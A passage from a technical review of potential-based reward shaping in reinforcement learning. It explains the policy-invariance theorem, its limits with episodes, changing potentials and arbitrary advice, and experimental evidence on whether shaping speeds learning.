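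Another safe change in the same work alters individual rewards but keeps the expected reward the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for the first and subtracting 1 from the reward for the second leaves the action's average reward unchanged. But if the action actually leads to the first state 60% of the time, the same change raises its average reward by 0.2, and the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

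I read the converse as a statement about how much a designer has to check. A potential function needs no checking against the task, while any other bonus can also leave the best policy unchanged, but only because of facts about the task that someone has to verify, and recheck whenever the reward or discount factor changes.

### The ideal potential is the solution itself

Any Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer can choose the one that makes learning easiest. A good candidate is the optimal value function V*, which gives the best expected return from each state. Since Q' = Q* − Φ, setting Φ = V* makes the optimal value of every state in the shaped task zero.

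In the corridor, V* is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 3, and 0 for the exit. With these potentials, every move to the right earns exactly 0, including the move into the exit, where the potential of cell 3 cancels the reward of 1. A move left earns −0.17 from cell 2 and −0.19 from cell 3, and bumping into the wall in cell 1 earns −0.08. Each penalty equals the return that the mistake loses. The agent can learn the best policy by looking only at its next reward, which removes the credit assignment problem. Parr makes the same point with value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states. If it starts from zero, it converges in one iteration.

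However, a designer who knows V*, the reward for each action and the state it leads to has already solved the task, because the best action is the one with the highest reward plus discounted next value. Shaping is useful only when a rough estimate of V* is much easier to get than V* itself. In their grid experiments, for example, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated V* from the remaining distance to the goal.

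A rough estimate can be badly wrong in places. Suppose the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, without discounting, and the agent from the previous section stands two cells from the goal with a wall in between. The first five moves towards the gap take the agent further from the goal and earn it a shaping reward of about −3.4. The rest of the route earns 5.4, for a total of 2, the same as any other route to the goal. The potential still discourages the correct moves early in training, but it can't make the wrong route optimal.

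### A potential works like a starting guess

Four years after the theorem, Wiewiora found a simpler way to get the same effect. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* concerns Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After each move, the agent calculates an error:

error = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

The learner then adds a fraction α of the error to Q(s, a). Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s.

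Suppose both learners move from cell 2 to cell 3 of the corridor, whose potentials are −0.6 and −0.3. The task reward is 0. The first learner's table starts at zero, so its error is the shaping reward, 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.6 = 0.33. The second learner's table starts at the potentials, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.3) − (−0.6), which is also 0.33. With α = 0.5, both raise their estimate for going right by 0.165.

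The proof extends this by induction. If the two tables have changed by equal amounts so far, the next error is the same for both, and so is the next update. The tables therefore always differ only by Φ(s).

This also explains why a potential can't make the final policy worse, because it acts as a first guess that experience gradually overwrites. The equivalence also shows that a potential can slow learning if it is too low. Wiewiora, drawing on Koenig and Simmons, notes that starting values below the optimum can lead to exponential learning time.

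The equivalence holds only if both learners have the same sequence of experiences. They will generate statistically identical sequences only if their choice of action depends only on the differences between action values within a state. Almost all common rules meet this condition, including always taking the highest-valued action, occasionally taking a random one, and the softmax rule, which makes higher-valued actions more likely. A rule that chose actions in proportion to their values would not, because values of 2 and 1 would give odds of two to one, but adding 10 to each would make the odds nearly even.

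The proof also assumes that the learned values are stored in a table. For tasks with discrete states, Wiewiora advised setting the initial values instead of using shaping rewards. The results extend to Sarsa and related methods, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming they hold for neural networks. A designer can't easily set a network's initial output for each state, and an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Shaping may still be worth using with neural networks because its potential can be any function of the state.

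### Advice about particular actions

A potential over states can only represent which states are good, but a person often knows something more specific, such as "turn left here". In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended potentials to state-action pairs, Φ(s, a), and proposed two ways to use them.

Look-ahead advice compares the current pair with the next one:

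F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

The shaping rewards cancel along a trajectory as before, except for the term −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is choosing. The optimal shaped values become Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the values of different actions in the same state shift by different amounts.

This can turn good advice into bad behaviour. In cell 2 of the corridor, going right is worth 0.9 and going left 0.73. Suppose a person correctly recommends going right by giving it a potential of 0.5 and going left a potential of 0. After learning, the shaped values are 0.4 for right and 0.73 for left. An agent that picks the action with the higher shaped value goes left, away from the exit.

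To correct this, the agent adds the potential back and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). This restores the values 0.9 and 0.73. It also makes the advice useful from the start, because an agent whose table is still all zeros will follow it. The learning update must choose the next action a' in the same way. The agent then behaves just like an unshaped learner whose table starts at Φ(s, a).

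Look-back advice compares the current pair with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous s, previous a) / γ

Now the agent receives a recommended action's potential when it takes the action, and that potential divided by γ is subtracted from its reward on the next step. From any step onwards, the discounted shaping rewards add up to minus the previous state-action pair's potential divided by γ. The agent can no longer change its previous action, so this total is the same whatever it does next, and it can choose actions in the usual way.

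The drawback is that the agent receives different rewards for the same action in the same state, depending on how it got there. A table with one entry per state and action averages over these differences. The shaping rewards cancel exactly in the return of a whole trajectory, but they may not cancel exactly in each one-step update, where the estimate for the next state mixes visits that arrived by different routes.

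## Does the guarantee survive episodes, changing potentials and arbitrary advice?

The guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes that the agent acts forever, so that the last term in the sum of its shaping rewards, γ^T Φ(s_T), shrinks to zero. But most training consists of episodes that end. Designers may also want to revise the potential during training, or to reward whatever seems right without working out a potential.

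### Tasks that end

If an episode ends after N moves, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains in the return. The agent's actions determine where the episode ends and therefore the size of this term. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two endings from a state with a potential of 0.

| Ending | Task reward | Potential of the ending | Shaped reward with γ = 0.9 |
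| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 |

The agent should choose the second ending, but shaping makes it choose the first for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Giving every terminal state a potential of zero fixes this, because the two endings are then worth 0 and 100 again.

Grześ had earlier suggested paying no shaping reward on the final move. That only shifts the problem back by one state, because the sum now stops at γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)). If the states just before the two endings had potentials of 1,000 and 10, the agent would still go the wrong way.

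Without discounting, terminal states can also share any other constant potential, since it adds the same amount to the return of every finished episode. This is why a potential of 9 at the goal did no harm in the four-state chain. With discounting, even if there is only one goal, a nonzero potential there can change which policy is best. If the exit of the four-cell corridor had a potential of −2, leaving from cell 3 would change the return by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 compared with never leaving, so the agent would do better to stay inside.

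The rule also covers time limits. A state where the clock runs out is terminal for that episode, so its potential must be zero there, although it keeps its usual potential in other episodes. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, about 4% of the final potential would otherwise remain in the return. A potential of 10 would leave 0.39, which is a lot in a task whose goal pays at most 1. (The rule can have a side effect early in training, because a state with a negative potential then pays a one-off bonus for any ending, including a death.)

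With several agents, a non-zero terminal potential can create a new equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. Grześ uses a two-move game that gives both players a reward of 10, 9 or −10. No equilibrium leads to −10, because the first player can always switch to the branch that gives 9. But if the −10 ending has a potential of, say, 30, it is worth 20 without discounting, and both players will aim for it.

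The leftover term is useful in algorithms such as R-max, which learns a model of the task and plans with it, treating each unfamiliar state as the end of a plan with the highest possible return. If all unfamiliar states have a potential of zero, shaping has no effect on where R-max explores. Grześ proved that unfamiliar states can have any non-negative potential without removing the algorithm's optimism, so a designer can use higher potentials to send the agent to promising states first. Earlier work had required the potential to be at least as high as the optimal value, a requirement Grześ traced to an algebraic mistake.

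### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if each potential carries the time at which the agent arrived in the state. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give the formula as

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s)

Here t is the time of arrival in s, and t + 1 is the time of arrival in s'. When the agent leaves a state, the formula subtracts the same number it added on arrival, even if the potential has changed in between.

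Suppose cell 3 of the corridor has a potential of −0.3 when the agent arrives from cell 2, and the training program raises it to 1, its ideal value, before the agent leaves. Arriving contributed 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.27 to the return. Leaving should cancel this by contributing +0.27, but that requires the old potential. With the new potential, leaving contributes −0.9, so the visit reduces the return by 1.17 in total. The exit is worth only 0.9 from cell 2, so the agent would do better to avoid cell 3.

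Many deep learning agents have this problem because they use a replay buffer, a store of past moves that the learner repeatedly samples at random. Suppose the buffer keeps each move with the shaping reward that applied at the time, and the moves out of cell 3 were made after the revision and all the others before it. With the old potentials of −0.9 and −0.6 for cells 1 and 2, the stored reward for moving from cell 2 to cell 3 is 0.33. The stored reward for leaving cell 3 is 1 − 1 = 0. The agent therefore values going right from cell 2 at 0.33 and retreating to cell 1 and staying there at 0.6, so it learns to stay in the corridor even though the new potential is better than the old one.

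To avoid this, the buffer can store only the states and the task reward, and the program can recalculate both terms of F from one version of the potential whenever it draws a sample. Going right is then worth 1.5, and retreating is still worth 0.6. But the learner's estimates still reflect the old potential and need time to adjust. If the potential keeps changing quickly, they may never catch up. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of such changes and the learner's stability as unresolved, and lists reward normalisation as another threat to the guarantees. If a program rescales rewards during training, it may add a potential at one scale and subtract it at another.

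Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one can't in general be replaced by a choice of starting values.

### Turning any advice into a potential

People often want to encourage an action wherever it occurs, but potentials are poorly suited to this. Suppose an expert gives "go right" a potential of 1 in two neighbouring cells. Without discounting, an agent that goes right in both earns a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for the first move, so the advice has no effect.

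Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way around this, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). The expert writes any reward function as advice. Alongside its usual action values, the agent learns a second table Φ(s, a), trained on the advice with its sign reversed. Once that table has settled, its Bellman equation holds on average:

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s', a')

Rearranging gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The left side has the form of a potential-based reward, and the right side is the expert's advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy would stay the same as long as the second table started at zero.

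They tested the method on the 20 × 20 grid, with advice that rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received this advice as a plain bonus did worse over time, because it found a loop that kept giving it the bonus. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one without advice.

A second test was cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it for up to 10,000 steps. The advice was to push in the direction the pole leans. The table gives the average number of steps in the last tenth of training.

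| Shaping | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice as a plain bonus | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used directly as a potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Learned potential (DPBA) | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The plain bonus did well here because the task is to keep going for as long as possible, so collecting the bonus in a loop does little harm.

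The guarantee was suspect. If the shaping reward equals the advice on average, the agent is training on the task reward plus the advice, the same sum that trapped the agent with the plain bonus. Five years later, Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the flaw in the proof.

The original proof sums the shaping rewards from the start of training, which gives a shift in the action values of −Φ₀(s, a), or zero. That is correct only for the first action the agent takes. From any later time t, the sum is −Φ_t(s, a), which depends on the current table, is no longer zero and differs between actions. If bad advice has lowered Φ to −1 for going left in cell 2 of the corridor, and Φ for going right is still 0, the shaped value of going left rises from 0.73 to 1.73. Going right is still worth only 0.9, so the agent goes left.

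Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. A bad expert rewarded moves away from the goal, and the DPBA agent never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration. One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, even on a grid this small. The earlier experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only helpful advice.

The proof also suggests a correction, in which the agent adds the current Φ_t(s, a) back to its action values before it chooses an action, as with look-ahead advice. In the 2 × 2 grid, the corrected agent found the best policy despite the bad expert. But with a good expert, who rewarded moves towards the goal, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

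This happens because Φ changes between the update of an action's value and the correction. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative. Suppose Φ for a recommended action was −0.5 when the agent last updated that action's value, so the value includes a bonus of 0.5. If Φ has since fallen to −0.8, adding it back makes the action's value 0.3 lower than it would be without advice. Even a perfectly timed correction would only restore the values of an agent without advice, so it is unclear how it would speed up learning.

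### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward altogether. The agent learns its action values Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ from the negated advice in a separate table. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. Good advice influences which experiences the agent has early on, when it needs the most help. Once ξ is zero, the agent chooses by its task values alone and can learn the best policy like an ordinary agent. Strictly speaking, this method is not reward shaping, because the advice acts on the agent's choice of actions rather than on its reward.

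PIES found the best policy in the 2 × 2 grid with either expert. Good advice helped only slightly there, since an agent without advice also learns the task within a few episodes. The improvement was clearer in the 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole.

C is hard to choose. Behboudian and colleagues used C = 5 for the bad expert and C = 50 for the good one, so the bad advice was gone after about five episodes. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way in advance. A slow fade is still safe in the long run, but it prolongs the effect of bad advice, while a fast fade wastes good advice.

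### Learning how much weight a bonus deserves

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the training process judge the advice. They multiply the shaping reward f by a learned weight z, which can differ for each state and action:

training reward = r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

The method alternates between two problems, an approach known as bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy on the weighted sum. At the upper level, the program adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more of the true reward r. If a weight made an action more likely and that action has a high true return, the program moves the weight further in the same direction.

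The hard part is working out how a change in the weights would change the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives the weights to the policy network as an extra input, so that their effect can be calculated directly. The second traces their effect through the most recent policy update, and the third also includes their effect through earlier updates.

They tested all three on a version of cart-pole with a limit of 200 steps and a reward of −1 if the pole falls. The baseline, a widely used learning algorithm called PPO, reached about 170 steps when it could choose between two fixed pushes. With a helpful shaping reward, every shaping method came close to 200. When the agent could vary the force, two of the bi-level methods raised the average weight from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8.

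Hu and colleagues then penalised the agent for bringing the pole closer to upright. A plain bonus and DPBA both did poorly, which is independent evidence that DPBA doesn't protect against bad advice. The bi-level methods learned negative weights, which turned the penalty into a reward. With variable force, two of them came close to PPO's unshaped result of about 180 steps, while the one that gives the weights to the policy reached only 130. With two fixed pushes, the better two exceeded PPO's result.

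In these tests the advice was either all good or all bad, and a single learned weight for the whole task worked faster than separate ones. Separate weights were useful when the advice was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for a pole leaning left.

The MuJoCo experiments used five simulated robots and a shaping reward that favoured low joint torque, which can conflict with moving fast. On the one-legged hopper, the two methods that trace policy updates did far better than the alternatives. With these methods, torque fell at first and then rose again as the weights changed. Hu and colleagues note that these scores may fall short of the best available results because the shaping reward made the tasks harder.

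This approach doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It also depends on the agent receiving some true reward. The formula for adjusting the weights multiplies each change by the true return, so if every return is zero, the weights don't change. In cart-pole, each fall provides a signal, but in a large maze with a reward only at the exit, the agent would have to find the exit before the method could evaluate the advice.

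### Bonuses for novelty and curiosity

For such mazes, researchers often add a bonus for exploring. A simple version gives a bonus of 1 for the first visit to a state, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Random network distillation (RND) extends the idea to tasks with too many states to count. One neural network with random, fixed weights produces an output for each state, and a second network learns to predict that output. The agent receives the prediction error as a bonus, which is large in unfamiliar states.

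These bonuses can change the best policy. An agent may keep watching a screen that shows random images, because they never become predictable. The theorem about potentials over states doesn't cover these bonuses, since the bonus for a state depends on what the agent has done before.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) corrects the bonus with a method called PBIM. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts them all, each scaled up to offset the discounting. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent receives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 before a third and final step. The amount subtracted is 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9, or about 1.79. Discounted by two steps, that is 1.45, which is also the discounted value of the two bonuses.

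PBIM keeps the best policy even though it gives the terminal state a nonzero potential, so Grześ's rule is sufficient but not necessary. The actual requirement is that the current action can't change the sum of the remaining terms. Under PBIM, that sum depends only on bonuses the agent has already earned.

The proof requires episodes that end and a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Bonuses based on visit counts or RND meet the second condition. Empowerment, a bonus for states where the agent can still influence a lot, generally does not.

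If the bonuses cancel, they can help only because the agent explores while it is still learning about the repayment. But when the repayment is a large penalty at the end of every episode, it can also teach the agent that late states are bad, and in a maze those are often near the goal. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that both the bonuses and the repayment average about zero.

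Forbes and colleagues tested both versions with a visit-count bonus in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. The table shows how many training steps each method needed, followed by the average episode length afterwards. The two settings also differ in γ, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Method | Strong bonus, γ = 0.995 | Weak bonus, γ = 0.99 |
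| --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | never converged | 2.95 million; 35.9 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million; 62.0 | 1.46 million; 37.3 |
| PBIM | never converged | 2.29 million; 37.1 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million; 51.2 | 1.67 million; 36.4 |

With the strong bonus, normalised PBIM learned almost five times as fast as the plain bonus and found shorter routes. The plain bonus was slightly faster when the bonus was weak. PBIM without normalisation has the same guarantee but failed completely in the harder setting.

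*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes generalized reward matching (GRM), a scheme in which the designer decides when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. Every bonus must be subtracted exactly once, in one go or in parts, and never before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues proved that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policy fits this scheme. Subtracting each bonus immediately cancels it, and subtracting them all at the end gives PBIM. With a delay of one step, the shaping reward is the current bonus minus 1/γ times the previous one, which has the same form as look-back advice.

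Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very few rewards. PBIM never scored a point, although they ran each version only once. The penalty PBIM applies at the end of an episode to cancel an early bonus grows exponentially with the episode's length. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but over ten runs each, both versions of GRM scored significantly lower than plain RND.

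They also adapted PIES by fading the RND bonus itself to zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, got worse as the bonus disappeared, and never recovered. In this game the agent seems to need the bonus throughout training.

Their own method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where it would reverse a decision. It uses two sets of value estimates, one for the game's reward and one for the bonus. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 in the game and +0.8 in bonuses. The total of +0.3 would make a bad action look good, so ADOPS lowers the bonus by slightly more than 0.3. If the advantage in bonuses were only +0.2, the action would still look bad, so ADOPS would leave the bonus alone. For an action that is good in the game but poor in bonuses, ADOPS raises the bonus just enough to stop the action from looking bad.

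Unlike GRM, this method lets the agent keep more bonus for some actions than for others, and it works even if episodes never end or the bonus depends on later actions. But it needs accurate value estimates. These are poor early in training, so a variant called ADOPES starts with the plain bonus and gradually phases in the correction. The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm won't converge to a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state.

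Over 20 runs each, ADOPS and ADOPES both scored significantly higher than PIES, and they also beat GRM and PBIM. Both finished above plain RND, with a p-value of 0.038 for ADOPES. That is modest evidence from one game, and the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three variants. A version of ADOPES with half the usual bonus learned even faster, which suggests that the usual RND bonus is too large for this game and that plain RND might close part of the gap with a smaller one.

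## Does shaping that preserves the best policy make learning faster?

Policy invariance concerns what an agent would learn with unlimited experience, and it puts no limit on how long learning takes. Suppose a designer mistakenly gives cells 1 to 3 of the four-cell corridor potentials of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The best policy is still to leave, but from cell 2 the shaping reward is −0.33 for a move right and +0.21 for a move left, so the agent starts by heading for the wall. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains this by showing that a potential works like a set of starting estimates, which can be good or bad.

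### The 1999 grid worlds

The first experiments, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, used open square grids with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Every move costs 1, and there is no discounting. A move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent goes in a random direction. An agent that heads for the goal therefore gets about 0.8 cells closer per move, which suggests this estimate of a state's value:

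Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

The Manhattan distance is the number of columns plus the number of rows still to cross. On a 10 × 10 grid, the start is 18 cells from the goal and has a potential of −22.5.

Without shaping, every move earns −1. With Φ₀, an attempt to move towards the goal earns 0 on average and an attempt to move away earns −2, so the learner can usually tell good moves from bad ones by the next reward. Ng, Harada and Russell also tried half of this potential, which reduces the difference between the two averages from 2 to 1. Both versions sped up learning.

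In a second task, the agent had to visit four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 at each flag. The formula includes 0.5 because an agent between two flags is, on average, halfway to the next one. This crude potential also helped, and so did a more finely tuned one.

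These tests favoured shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that Manhattan distance equals the length of the shortest path in a grid without walls, so Φ₀ was already close to the right answer.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) explained the benefit of shaping with a quantity they called the reward horizon. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the best policy visits, the rewards of the next H moves are enough to identify the best next move. Those rewards must also be steady enough for the agent to distinguish the best plan from other plans in a reasonable number of tries.

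In the four-cell corridor, the horizon is 3, because an agent in cell 1 has to look three moves ahead to see the exit reward. With the ideal potential V*, the horizon is 1.

Laud and DeJong designed an algorithm that tries every plan of H moves from a state, keeps the first move of the best plan, and goes on to the next state. With four actions and no randomness, there are 4 plans when H is 1, 1,024 when H is 5, and over a million when H is 10, so learning time grows exponentially with the horizon H. But it grows only a little faster than the number of states that matter to the best policy, and it does not depend on the size of the rest of the task.

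The proof assumes that episodes have a fixed start and a maximum length, that rewards are bounded, and that the algorithm knows H. Ordinary learners don't search this way, so Laud and DeJong also ran Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker. They took a shaping reward that worked well and delivered it less and less often. Each figure comes from the average of ten runs.

| When the walker received the shaping reward | Episodes until it averaged 11 metres |
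| --- | --- |
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

The ordering fits the theory, and Laud reports the same pattern in a grid world with random moves. But the walking experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The walker received the average of the shaping rewards for each interval instead of their sum, so longer delays also reduced the total shaping reward.

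Littman (2022) recommends designing rewards that give a short lookahead and a large action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the others. A potential over states can shorten the lookahead but doesn't change the action gap.

### Ruling out parts of the task

Another theory concerns how much of a task the agent can skip. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The paper's version also has the designer supply an estimate of each state's best value, and a factor β such that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. The algorithm caps its own value for each state at β times the designer's estimate, and it gives smaller exploration bonuses where those estimates are low.

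Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 10, and the designer's estimate for the other branch is 4. If β is 2, that branch can be worth at most 2 × 4 = 8. The algorithm's estimate for the best route stays at 10 or above with high probability, so after some visits it stops entering the other branch, however many states lie beyond it. If β is 3, the limit rises to 12, and the algorithm may have to explore the whole branch.

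Gupta and colleagues proved a bound on regret, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. For the standard UCBVI algorithm, the main term grows with the square root of the number of states. In the new bound, only the states that the estimates can't rule out count towards that term. The proof assumes a finite number of states, rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of fixed length, and states that can each occur at only one time step.

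Gupta and colleagues tested shaping in simulated mazes, using estimates they made by distorting the true optimal values, which a designer wouldn't have. Shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on one side, because the estimates ruled out the other half. It helped less in a corridor with only one way to go. Moderate errors in the estimates made little difference, but large ones slowed learning.

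This result shows that rough knowledge of values can greatly reduce exploration when an algorithm is built to use it. The algorithm never adds the estimates to the reward, so this isn't potential-based shaping, and the result doesn't show whether an ordinary learner would benefit from the same knowledge in the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) still call the choice of potential an open challenge in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*.

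### A pre-registered comparison of two distances

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this directly with PPO. They chose their main comparisons and statistical tests before running the experiments, so they couldn't pick whichever measure looked best afterwards. They did 160 runs of 3 million steps each, with ten runs per condition.

The barrier with a single gap is a wall in the SimpleCrossing task and lava in the LavaCrossing task. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory of what it saw earlier.

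One potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other is minus the length of the shortest path around the barrier. Both are scaled to run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The training program calculates them from the full map, which the agent can't see.

The main measure is the area under the success curve, which is roughly the agent's average success rate over training. The success tests use new maps and only the task reward.

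| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat no shaping by 0.27 with the larger view and 0.35 with the smaller one (the study calculated these differences from unrounded averages). After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values were 0.0499 and 0.007, so the evidence is borderline for the larger view and much stronger for the smaller one. The shortest-path potential also beat the straight-line one, by 0.39 and 0.34. The straight-line potential did not differ detectably from no shaping.

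The unshaped agents' main problem on LavaCrossing was finding the gap. In a check of five runs with the larger view, the agent never crossed the lava line in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time. The shortest-path potential rewards exactly the moves that lead through the gap, while the straight-line potential can reward moves towards the barrier.

SimpleCrossing left little room for improvement. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential lowered the average success rate there by 0.12 (p = 0.002), even though it left the best policy unchanged. The researchers also found no evidence for their expectation that shaping would help more when the agent saw less.

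The potential form still mattered a great deal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's one-sided bonus used the same straight-line distance but failed in all 20 runs. In an episode that ran out of time, agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 in extra reward with that bonus, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 with the straight-line potential.

### More deaths early in training

Both potentials increased the number of deaths in lava while the agents were still learning. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

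| View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

The likely cause is the rule that terminal states must have a potential of zero. Halfway to the goal, the agent's potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava raises it to zero, which earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12 under the straight-line potential. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted shaping reward, so only the task reward separates them. Death is therefore never the best choice, but an untrained agent hasn't yet learned about the task reward it gives up by dying.

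Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of cells next to lava by about 0.12. This didn't speed up learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. This may be because, under the formula, the reward for stepping into lava is minus the potential of the cell the agent leaves, so lowering that potential raised the reward by the same amount.

These deaths do no damage in a simulation. For a robot learning in the real world, a potential that speeds up learning could still be a bad choice if it causes more accidents during training.

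### The reward for standing still

On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. In those runs, the agents moved in loops, and nearly every training episode reached the 324-step limit. The other seven runs ended with success rates of 94% to 100%, and none of the unshaped runs failed.

One suspect was a term that appears when we split the shaping reward in two:

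γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The part in brackets is the agent's progress. The rest, (γ − 1)Φ(s'), is a term that the agent receives at every step, even if it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1, this term is +0.01 per step. An agent that stays at the start for 324 steps collects 3.24 from it, while an agent that succeeds in 20 steps collects only about 0.1.

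In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time had a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for one that reached the goal. With discounting, standing at the start forever earns 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. Walking to the goal earns the same total shaping reward, plus the task reward. But PPO learns from short stretches of experience and imperfect value estimates rather than exact returns, and in this study the program also rescaled the rewards.

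A designer can change the sign of the per-step term by adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. The reward for each ordinary step then falls by c(1 − γ), and the reward for the step that ends the episode falls by c. The total discounted reward of every finished episode falls by exactly c, so the ranking of policies stays the same, apart from a small effect at the time limit.

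Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried c = 1, which slightly penalizes standing still almost everywhere but also weakens the signal at the goal. With a shortest path of 12 cells, the last step has a shaping reward of about −0.92, which nearly cancels its task reward of about 0.94.

After the shift, two of ten runs still never learned, and the agents looped in 47% of test episodes, compared with 41% before. The per-step term alone therefore can't explain the failures. The researchers suggest that the rescaling of rewards may have interfered, or that the agent may have been unable to predict shaped values that depend on its position on a map it mostly couldn't see. They tested neither explanation, and they chose the shift experiment after seeing the failures. The overall difference between the shortest-path potential and no shaping in this setting was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

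### Matching the potential to the starting estimates

A shift can make a much bigger difference to Q-learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, first showed that even a perfect potential can fail. They used V* as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, so every correct move earned zero. When all estimates started at zero, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle. When the estimates started at 1 or −1, the agent didn't learn the task within 100,000 steps.

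The reason lies in the first update of each estimate. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the agent compares Q₀ with the reward it has just received plus γQ₀. The estimate therefore rises only if

shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

Ideally, every move to a higher potential, and no other move, would meet this condition. But if estimates start too high, even correct moves look worse than expected, and the agent has to try every other move first. If they start too low, the first move the agent tries looks good, and the agent keeps repeating it. A penalty of 1 per step has the same effect as starting too high.

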